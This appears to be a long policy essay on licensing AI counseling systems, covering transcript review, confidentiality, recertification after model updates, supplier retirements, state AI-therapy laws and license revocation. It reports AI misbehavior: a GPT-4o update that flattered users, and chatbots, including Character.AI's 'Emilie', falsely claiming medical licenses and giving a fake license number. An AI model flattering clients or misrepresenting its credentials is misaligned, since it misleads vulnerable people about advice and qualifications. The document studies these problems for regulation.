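The reading would take about 117 hours a month, less than one full-time job, at five minutes for each randomly selected conversation and ten for each flagged one. If a human counselor holds 1,000 sessions a year, 10,000 conversations a month is the work of about 120 counselors. One reviewer could read 12% of those conversations, a far larger share than anyone sees of a private counselor's work. The on-call clinicians and follow-up calls would cost extra.

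The sample could stay the same size as the service grows. A random 1,000 conversations out of 100,000 would measure the error rate about as precisely as 1,000 out of 10,000. Random sampling also suits AI better than hospital staff. Sandborg and colleagues note that when radiologists reviewed random samples of one another's work, they very rarely identified a poor performer. A thousand cases split among 50 radiologists is only 20 each, while a thousand conversations with one AI counselor all count toward the same record.

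The thresholds for the random sample allow for chance variation. If four errors a month is normal, ten or more would occur by chance less than once in ten years. If the error rate tripled, the sample would reach ten errors in about three months out of four. If the rate only doubled, the sample would reach ten in 28% of months, but it would usually reach seven, which would double the size of the next sample. A board might reasonably decide that four errors a month is too many. In that case, the company should fix the system before release instead of setting a threshold that it will cross every month.

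Pausing the service can also hurt clients, some of whom may be relying on it that week. The company should usually first stop accepting new clients and have people review more of the existing conversations. If the fault affects only one kind of work, such as advice on eating, the company could switch that off. A complete shutdown makes sense when the service is dangerous to clients generally, and the company should have human counselors ready to take over.

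### Who may read a client's transcripts

All this reading conflicts with one of a counselor's main duties, keeping what clients say confidential. A human counselor might reduce an hour to a paragraph of notes, while an AI system can keep every word, including things the client has told nobody else. In 2020 a hacker used stolen records to blackmail clients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of therapy clinics, and full transcripts could be even more damaging.

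The legal protection of AI counseling transcripts is uncertain. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a police officer keep her sessions with a licensed social worker out of a federal lawsuit. The Court based its decision on the relationship between a patient and a licensed therapist, so a client of an AI counselor may not have the same protection. A state that licenses AI counselors should specify whether courts and the police can get the transcripts.

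Several precautions would reduce the risk. Sharma and colleagues propose removing identifying details before analysis, encrypting the records, logging every access and telling clients about the AI before their first session. Pillai and colleagues ran their models locally instead of sending transcripts to an outside company. They found that removing names and places sometimes took away details that mattered for the rating. Even without names, a story about a small-town dentist's divorce may identify the dentist. Someone must also be able to link a transcript back to the client, so that a reviewer who sees that the client is in danger can contact them.

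Clients may say less to an AI counselor if they know someone could read the conversation. Suppose 80 of 100 suicidal clients would tell it about their thoughts in private, and it would mishandle 5 of those 80. Reviewers who caught 4 of the 5 in time would help those 4 people. But if the possibility of review kept 8 clients from disclosing, more people would lose a chance of help than gain it. Review might still be worthwhile, because fixing a fault also protects later clients, but that depends on how many people it deters from disclosing.

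Clients of human trainees often know that a supervisor may watch their recordings, and they still improve, which is somewhat reassuring. However, some people may turn to a chatbot because they don't want another person to know. During the supervised period, a state could test whether being monitored makes clients disclose less by randomly assigning them to have either 2% or 20% of their conversations read, telling each group its percentage, and comparing how many mention suicidal thoughts.

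Hiding the review would be dishonest, and clients who found out might never trust the service again. A better compromise would be to let clients opt out of the random sample but not emergency alerts. If the people who opted out were the most distressed, the sample would make the service look safer than it was. The company should report how many clients opted out and compare their questionnaire scores with everyone else's.

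## Continuing education, license renewal and model updates

Unless someone complains, a licensing board mostly hears from counselors when they renew their licenses. Renewal rules suit people, who change slowly and may fall behind in their field. An AI system can change overnight for every client, so a check every year or two is a poor fit.

### How counselors and doctors renew

Texas counselors must complete 24 hours of continuing education every two years, including six on ethics and three on competence with distinct populations, according to the Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *Renewing an LPC License*. Counselors who supervise trainees also need six hours on supervision, which count toward the 24. Kansas requires 30 hours every two years, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *Continuing education for licensees*, and Louisiana requires 40, under the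 Louisiana Administrative Code's *Section LX-705*. Kentucky counselors need six hours on suicide risk every six years, according to the Kentucky Board of Licensed Professional Counselors' *Continuing education requirements*.

Within these limits, counselors mostly choose their own courses. A review by ABMS (2024), the umbrella body for American medical specialty boards, cites research showing that the least skilled people are the worst at judging their own skill. A counselor who misses signs that a client is suicidal, for example, may see no need for a course on recognizing them.

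Specialty boards, which certify doctors in fields such as pediatrics, test them more strictly. Most hospitals require the certificate, although it is separate from a state license. Certificates once lasted for life, but the boards now retest their members, partly because doctors' knowledge declines with time since training.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) requires doctors to earn 100 points for learning activities every five years to keep their certificate. They must also either pass an exam every ten years or answer questions online every quarter. In 2025, 99% of certificates met the testing requirement, but this figure mostly reflects participation. About 90% met it through the quarterly questions, which began in most specialties in 2022 and lead to a pass-or-fail decision only after five years. Everyone who fell short in that program in 2025 did so only because they didn't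 participate enough.

### Whether courses and retesting improve care

Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a 2021 review, covered 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. For outcomes with a yes-or-no answer, courses improved compliance with recommended practice by an average of 6.8 percentage points and patients' outcomes by 3.3 points, compared with no intervention. The median improvements were smaller, at 4 points for practice and 0.1 points for patients, or about one extra good outcome per 1,000 patients.

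The reviewers couldn't tell whether interactive workshops work better than lectures. Courses seemed to help more with simple behaviors than with complex ones, which is discouraging for counseling. The studies measured whether professionals adopted particular recommended practices, but a counselor can meet much of the Texas requirement with unrelated courses.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive hospitalizations* (2014) is the best test of mandatory recertification. It compared about 950 internists certified in 1989, who kept their certificates for life, with about 950 certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001. Preventable hospital stays rose by almost exactly the same amount among both groups' patients, and the study was large enough to make a difference of more than about 3% unlikely. Annual costs per patient grew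 slightly less, by $167, for the doctors who had to recertify. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, found no difference on ten measures of care between 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime ones.

Studies by the certifying board are more favorable. ABIM (2025) reports that hospital patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the quarterly questions were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. But the researchers used patients from the two years before the doctors started answering the questions, so the result can't show that the program improved anyone's care. In ABIM's *Hospitalized Heart Attack and Heart Failure Patients Die Less Frequently When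 Treated* (2022), patients of doctors who kept up their certification had 18.9% lower mortality than patients of those who did not, but better doctors may be more willing to recertify.

These results are consistent if tests can identify weaker doctors without improving them much. Identifying weak performers would be enough for an AI system, since nobody expects it to learn from an exam. But the link between scores and patients' outcomes comes from studies of people and may not hold for AI. None of the studies covered counselors.

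### How an update can go wrong

A counselor who takes no courses for two years will change little. An unchanged language model retains what it learned but can go out of date, for instance by recommending a crisis line that has closed. A yearly test would catch much of this, but it is less useful when a developer changes the model.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement to good advice. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. Its release process had no test for flattery, so good scores on other tests couldn't rule the problem out. The company also expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. In about a year, OpenAI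 had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name.

Replacing a model can hurt users even if the new one is safer. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest that followed and found emotional attachment to GPT-4o in about 27% of them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common such feelings were. Lai also cites a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days of removing it.

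OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o lasted. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of them tried to build their own versions before the deadline, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). There was also reason to welcome the retirement. The Decoder reports that a support group had compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o, though the model was so widely used that it might dominate such a list even if it were no more harmful than other models.

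Many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They ran each conversation five times with each of three models, and an automated judge scored the replies out of 10. The table shows the results for the oldest and newest models.

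| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Overall score | 9.07 | 9.20 |

The differences in crisis detection and avoiding harmful advice were statistically significant, but those in empathy and overall score were not. A board that looked only at the overall score would have concluded that little had changed. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for detecting the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.68 to 7.64. A board would therefore need a separate pass mark for each skill. Clinicians should also check results like these, because style can sway automated judges.

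### Three ways to recheck an AI system

Bressman and colleagues would have an AI system retake updated tests of each skill every year and report its clinical results to the board, according to Penn LDI. Yearly tests work well for finding a system that has gone out of date, but not for catching a bad update. An update released at a random time would wait six months on average for its test, whereas OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after about five days. If a developer released five major updates a year, the test would cover only the version in use that day. The clinical results might reveal a fault in the others, but only after clients had encountered it.

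Patel and Blumenthal propose retraining and recertification over time, as Craven describes. Retraining usually adds to a doctor's knowledge without changing most habits, so the exam can safely come months later. Retraining a language model can change behavior that nobody meant to change, so recertification should follow each retraining, before clients use the new version. It would still miss changes made without training, such as new instructions. OpenAI's first repair in April 2025 was one such change.

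The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with a device. This predetermined change control plan lists the changes, the test for each one and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker doesn't need a new review to release a listed change that passes its tests. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new submission.

Suppose the maker of an AI counselor plans to retrain it every quarter. The plan requires each version to ask directly about suicide in at least 95% of simulated conversations where a client hints at it. An update could raise that figure to 97% and also make the counselor agree with clients' harshest judgments of their families. The update would pass unless the plan also included a test for agreement.

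Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) point out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that even a real improvement can backfire. They discuss software that warns doctors when a patient is about to become unstable. A new version is just as accurate but gives its warning 15 minutes earlier. Doctors who respond may then find a patient who still looks well, and begin to ignore the alarm. The on-call clinicians behind an AI counselor might react the same way if it started flagging suicide risk a session earlier, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

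Gerke and colleagues warn that strict rules on updates may also discourage makers from improving their products, if each change means another review. A company that kept GPT-4o to avoid a review would have kept a model that was worse at detecting crises. A state could reduce this problem by letting companies release urgent safety fixes immediately and reviewing them afterward. Companies should also be free to go back to a version the state has already approved.

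For other changes, the state could base the amount of review on how much the product's replies change, because developers can't be relied on to judge whether their own updates are minor. After every change, the company would run the same large set of past and simulated conversations, including many dangerous ones. A language model's replies vary from run to run even without an update. If the new version's replies differed from the old version's by more than this normal variation, clinicians would read them and decide whether the product needed a new supervised period.

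### When a supplier retires the model

Suppose a company is licensed to offer an eight-week course of AI counseling for depression, and the license covers one product built on one named model. Each client has three conversations a week, and together clients have 10,000 a month, so about 770 people are in treatment at any time and about 96 start each week. The company doesn't own the model, and the supplier announces a date for retiring it.

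A model's retirement date can be only weeks away. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (2026), a question on a Microsoft help forum, a cloud customer had heard that GPT-4o-mini would retire in 45 days and asked whether to replace it before a live product stopped working. The counseling company would need almost three weeks to enroll 250 clients on a new model and another eight weeks to treat the last of them, about 75 days in all. With 45 days' notice, the old model would retire about a month before the new one finished its supervised period.

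The company would not have to repeat everything. The table shows a reasonable division.

| Part of the original review | Repeat it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks, insurance and emergency staff | No | They don't depend on the model |
| Skill tests and simulated crises | Yes, before any client uses the new model | Any skill may have changed, and the tests are cheap |
| Replies to moments from old sessions | Yes, before any client uses the new model | They show where the two models differ |
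| Planted errors for reviewers | Yes, with new errors | Reviewers have learned to spot the old model's mistakes |
| 250 clients, with every transcript read within a day | Yes | The old clients' results describe a different model |
| Check on clients after six months | Yes, but the service can continue meanwhile | Slow harm may differ, but waiting would close the service |

The company shouldn't skip the 250 clients just because the new model gives nearly the same replies to old sessions, since small differences add up. If clinicians judged 99% of the new replies equivalent to the old ones, a session with 40 replies would have a one-in-three chance of containing at least one that was meaningfully different. Over 24 sessions, almost every client would receive one. Some of the differences would be improvements, but the company couldn't tell how many from the old model's safety record.

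Old sessions also can't show how clients will respond to the new model. Gerke and colleagues suggest that retesting on past or simulated patients could be enough for a system that runs without human involvement. But counseling always has human involvement, because the client's reaction to one reply shapes the rest of the conversation.

The new clients should be people with depression, the group the license covers. It makes more sense to keep the model on the same work and temporarily return to the closer review of the first stage. Starting again with sleep diaries and other simple exercises would be safer but would reveal little about how the model treats depression. Reading all 6,000 transcripts would take about 500 hours. The routine monitoring sketched earlier takes about 1,400 hours a year, so one model change a year would increase the reading by a little over a third.

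Even this review could miss a loss of benefit. If the company assigned 250 clients to each model at random, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. Chatbots' average effect on depression in the review of 20 trials was 0.21, so the new model could lose most of that benefit without anyone noticing. Detecting a drop of 0.1 would take about 1,570 clients on each model. The company could approve the new model on safety grounds after 250 clients and keep comparing results as more clients joined, but only if the old model was still available.

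People already in treatment should finish with the old model if they can. If the supplier retires it too soon for that, the company should tell clients early, have a clinician call each one, and offer a human counselor to anyone who doesn't want to switch. The new model can read the old transcripts, so clients wouldn't have to repeat their stories, but some may still feel they are talking to a stranger. Lai found that people posting on X objected to losing the choice of model as well as the model itself, which is a good reason to give clients a say.

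The worst outcome would be for the new model to fail its review when the old one was no longer available. OpenAI could undo its April update because it still had the previous version, but this company would have nothing to go back to. As a condition of the license, a state could require six months' notice from the supplier or a second model that has already passed its tests. The company could instead use an open-weight model, which it can download and run for as long as it likes. It would then decide when to change models, but it would also have to notice when its model had become out of date.

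## Complaints, discipline and the laws against unlicensed practice

A counselor can lose their license over a client's complaint, and practicing without a license is illegal. An AI system has no license to revoke, so some states have restricted AI therapy by statute instead.

### From complaint to sanction

Suppose a Texas client reports that her counselor has been texting her at night and asking to meet for drinks. Staff at the Executive Council would first check whether the counselor holds a license and whether the conduct, if true, would break a rule. They might close a complaint that a counselor seemed cold at that stage. For the complaint about the texts and invitations, an investigator would ask the counselor to respond and collect records, including the text messages.

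Most complaints never reach a hearing, because the board dismisses them or the counselor agrees to a sanction. If the counselor contests the charge, an administrative law judge hears both sides and recommends a decision to the Executive Council. The counselor can appeal the council's final order in court. The process can take more than a year, and the counselor usually keeps seeing clients in the meantime. The council can suspend a license before a hearing only in an emergency.

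Sanctions range from a reprimand to revocation, with disciplinary probation in between. On probation, the counselor in this example might have to take a course on professional boundaries and pay for a supervisor who reviews cases and reports to the board.

Boards must report most formal sanctions to the National Practitioner Data Bank within 30 days, so that a counselor who loses a license in Texas can't quietly start again in Oklahoma. Other boards and employers such as hospitals can search the data bank, but clients can't.

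### How often boards act

Formal discipline is rare. Public Citizen, a consumer group that ranks state medical boards, has found that they take serious action against roughly 1 physician in 1,000 each year. The rates vary several-fold between states, probably more than the quality of doctors does. Counselors have been studied less, but the Texas counseling board dismissed 75 complaints in one quarter, which suggests that most complaints against counselors also end without a sanction.

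Boards often fail to act even when someone else has found a problem. In 2011 Public Citizen examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their privileges, and found that 55% had never faced any action by a state board. Hospitals generally report only restrictions that last more than 30 days, so few of these cases were trivial. Most counselors in private practice have no hospital overseeing them.

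Complaints also cluster around a few people. Marie Bismark and colleagues found in 2013 that 3% of Australian doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints about doctors. Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred (2007) found that American doctors who had been disciplined once were many times more likely than their colleagues to be disciplined later. This suggests that boards catch some repeat offenders, but that the first sanction often fails to solve the problem. A board that judges each complaint separately could dismiss five weak complaints about one counselor, even if they would look serious together.

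Patterns in complaints should be easier to see with AI, because every complaint about a product concerns the same system. If a product had a million clients and 1 in 10,000 complained each year, the board would have 100 complaints to compare. Investigators could also replay each conversation 50 times with the same version and count how often the mistake recurred, which is impossible with a human counselor. But this depends on clients complaining, and many young users tell nobody that they asked a chatbot for advice.

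### What the seven state laws forbid

Ruder counts seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, but some of these laws are narrower than a ban. Depending on the state, they forbid claiming that an AI system is a therapist, letting it give therapy, or letting it act without a professional's review.

Tennessee's law only concerns what AI claims to be. It prohibits developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a similar rule for conversational AI in Nebraska, which is not among the seven. These laws protect clients from being misled but do not make the advice safer.

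The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) goes further. It bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and organizing notes, but not to care for patients directly. The law applies to trainees too. A company faces a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation, and a professional who breaks the rules faces discipline by the relevant board.

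Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public. That professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even under supervision. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. After a hearing, violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

Illinois also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Legislators may have been thinking of software that reads faces, but the words could also cover a program that screens a counselor's sessions for missed signs of suicide risk. If so, the law would prohibit one of the more promising ways to supervise human counselors.

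Maine likewise requires a licensed professional to provide the therapy. Its law has exceptions for approved research and for tools authorized by the federal health department or the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick. Rhode Island's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a licensed professional to conduct therapy and bars professionals from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health.

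Colorado's law is stricter with professionals than with companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only while the professional, the client and the AI system are all interacting in real time. The act states that reviewing the conversation afterward doesn't count. Its restrictions on companies are mainly about what they claim. For example, they may not say that their AI provides psychotherapy or imply that it is equivalent to a licensed therapist.

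As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* would also have barred anyone but a regulated professional from offering psychotherapy, but the enacted version leaves this out. A counselor who let a chatbot treat a client's depression would break the new law, even if the counselor read every transcript that evening. A company with no counselors could offer similar conversations without breaking it if it was careful about its claims, although older laws on unlicensed practice might still apply. The Colorado House Democrats overstate what the law requires of companies when they say it ensures that licensed humans deliver psychotherapy.

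Colorado also exempts wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat a disorder and that disclose they are no substitute for clinical care. Most of the listed examples are low-risk, such as journaling and breathing exercises, but they also include safety planning, which helps a person get through a suicidal crisis. Another exemption covers products that the FDA has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, but only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so an app cleared to treat depression would apparently not qualify.

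Vermont's law is the most compatible with supervised practice. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is meant to stop AI from delivering mental health services "independently". A professional may use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". Permitted tools include FDA-authorized software that a professional prescribes or recommends. Clients can sue a company that breaks the law under the state's consumer protection act.

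It isn't clear when the professional must review the services. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes the review as coming first, but the word "first" isn't in the act. If a review the same evening is enough, an AI system could begin something close to supervised practice in Vermont now. Live counseling would be impractical if the professional had to approve each reply before the client saw it.

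### Which laws would block a probationary license

The table shows whether each state's law would allow an AI counselor to hold a probationary license under which clinicians read every transcript within a day.

| State | Main restriction | Could clinicians review afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Claims to be a qualified professional | Yes, under this law |
| Vermont | Services without a professional's review and approval | Possibly |
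| Colorado | Professionals' use of AI, and companies' claims | No, a supervising professional must take part live |
| Rhode Island | Therapy not conducted by a professional | Probably not |
| Maine | Therapy not provided by a professional | Only under the research or federal exceptions |
| Illinois | Therapeutic communication by AI | No |
| Nevada | AI programmed to provide professional care | No |

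A legislature that created such a license could change these laws at the same time, but a licensing board could not change them on its own. Even Tennessee might need to amend its law, because telling clients that an AI system has a counseling license could count as presenting it as a qualified professional.

Research could provide some of the evidence in the meantime. Colorado and Vermont allow studies approved by an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. The Nevada and Illinois acts have no such exception, although Illinois lawmakers have considered one.

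Illinois bill HB 5003 would let academic medical centers study AI therapy alongside care from licensed professionals. The centers would first test each system for safety and would monitor conversations in real time. A licensed professional would be ultimately responsible for participants' care. The state would keep a public registry of the studies and receive annual reports of serious harm. A center that passed off a commercial service as research would lose its exemption and could not seek another for at least two years.

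This is close to supervised practice, but without a full license at the end. ATA Action, a telehealth group, supports the bill in its *IL HB 5003 Comment Letter* (2026) but objects that patients could use software during its development and then lose access once the FDA had cleared it. A state that treated human trainees this way would let them see clients during training but not after graduation. The bill may not advance. The House canceled its committee hearing in March and sent it back to the Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026).

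*Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* describes plans in Virginia for two bills, one modeled on the Illinois act and another that would prohibit therapy bots from getting a license. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots if they tell users they are software and protect users' information, according to Quartz (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill this year, Senate Bill 903, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The bill would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for AI in formal health care, according to *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026). *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) reports that a licensed professional would have had to validate advice from AI. A California law passed in 2025 already forbids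 AI systems to impersonate health professionals.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania is trying to apply a much older law. On May 1, 2026, its medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practicing medicine without a license. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

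The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid medical license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

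Unlike the families in the private suits, Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, because its Medical Practice Act lets the board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice itself. The state could therefore act before a client came to harm, as a licensing board can.

Character.AI's obvious defense is that Emilie is fiction. The company has for some time displayed warnings that its characters aren't real people and that users shouldn't rely on them for professional advice. An actor doesn't need a medical license to play a psychiatrist, but actors don't offer to assess audience members for depression, and a warning may not protect the company much if the character then contradicts it. The company could also argue that a user created Emilie, but that argument is stronger for the character's name and description than for its replies, which the company's model generated.

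Even if the state wins, little might change. Removing Emilie would be easy, but users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, and the company would have to prevent all of them from claiming a license. Other companies have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that in June, after the state had sued, Spotlight PA reporters got chatbots on five websites to claim they were licensed to practice medicine in Pennsylvania.

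### Whether bans protect clients

The best argument for a ban is that nobody has shown AI counselors are safe. States bar untrained people from practicing therapy without waiting for proof that they do harm, and an AI system can reach far more clients than an untrained person can. A ban is also much easier to enforce than a staged license, which would need reviewers, statisticians and follow-up calls.

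The critics' main argument is that people will turn to general chatbots instead. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports that many of the laws don't cover products, such as ChatGPT, that are not marketed for therapy. Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the mental health app Earkick, said that millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back". She has a commercial interest in saying so, but surveys also show widespread use.

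Whether a ban reduces harm depends on how many people switch and how risky the alternative is. Suppose a therapy app seriously harms 1 in 1,000 users and a general chatbot harms 2 in 1,000. If a ban takes the app away from 100,000 people and 30% switch to the chatbot, the expected number of people harmed by AI falls from 100 to 60. If 70% switch, it rises to 140. With these numbers, the ban increases harm from AI if more than half of the users switch. It may also hurt some of those who stop using AI and get no other help.

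States could find out how many people switch by surveying residents before and after a ban takes effect and comparing them with people in a similar state without a ban. Rhode Island still has a few weeks to do the first survey before its law takes effect.

In Virginia's debate over a bill based on the Illinois act, the sponsor, a lawmaker named Maldonado, pointed to recent suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. But those chatbots weren't therapy products, so a ban on AI therapy might not have covered them. A law about how any chatbot must respond to a suicidal teenager would address those deaths more directly.

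Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that the state could deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment", but the trials so far don't support a description that strong. The more convincing objection to the Nevada and Illinois laws is that they leave little room to collect better evidence. Vermont will at least revisit the question, since its AI advisory council must recommend any further legislation by January 15, 2027.

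### Revoking an AI system's license

When a counselor loses a license, a few dozen clients may need someone new. Colleagues can often take them on, although some clients will wait or give up. An AI counselor may have far more clients, and if it lost its license, they would all lose their counselor at once.

If each of the 770 people in treatment with the depression service needed a weekly session with a human counselor who holds 20 sessions a week, the state would have to find about 39 counselors with no other clients. For a service with 100,000 clients, it would need 5,000.

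A board would therefore have to weigh the danger of leaving the system running against the danger of closing it suddenly. Suppose a fault seriously harms 1 in 1,000 clients each week, and a sudden closure would seriously harm 1 in 200, for example because they lose support during a crisis. With 100,000 clients, the fault harms 100 people a week and a sudden closure would harm 500. An orderly handover might halve the harm from closing to 250, but the fault would harm another 100 people each week until the handover ended. A two-week handover would then harm 450 people in total, fewer than a sudden closure, but a four-week handover would harm 650.

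The board would rarely know these numbers, but before granting a license it could require the company to have a plan for closing. The plan would include a way to identify the clients at highest risk so that clinicians could call them first. Clients who wanted to could give their transcripts to a new counselor.

Someone would also have to pay for the replacement care. At $100 a session, four sessions for each of the 770 clients would cost $308,000. The $50,000 minimum bond in the Cicero Institute's bill would pay for 500 sessions, less than one per client. A bond for this purpose should grow with the number of people in treatment.

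Boards should rarely revoke an AI system's license, because disciplinary probation may work better for an AI system than for a person. A board can tell a counselor not to treat teenagers but may not find out if the counselor disobeys. With an AI system, the board can require the company to block teenagers' accounts, return to daily review of transcripts and stop taking new clients, then check the company's records. These conditions would protect clients while the company fixed the problem. Revocation makes more sense if the company hid evidence or repeatedly failed to fix the problem.

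A state can revoke only its own license, so an AI counselor that loses its license in one state could keep treating clients in others. The National Practitioner Data Bank already takes reports on health care organizations as well as individuals, and could include AI companies. But its 30-day reporting deadline would be far too slow for a system that could harm many people every day. A state that suspends an AI counselor should notify the other states the same day and name the underlying model, because other companies may be using it.

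The company might also try to relaunch the product under another name. Fingerprints and a national record make it hard for a counselor to reapply under a new name, but a company can close, transfer its software to a new company and apply again within days. Background checks on the owners would catch some of these attempts. A rule like the two-year bar in the Illinois bill would also catch some, if it applied to the people who ran the old company as well as the company itself.

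The state could also test the software by giving the new product the conversations in which the old one had failed and checking whether it made the same mistakes. Similar replies wouldn't prove that it was the same product, since many honest companies may build on one model, but they would justify asking for the new product's instructions and version history. If the company had fixed the fault, it should be able to apply again, starting with supervised practice and a small number of clients.
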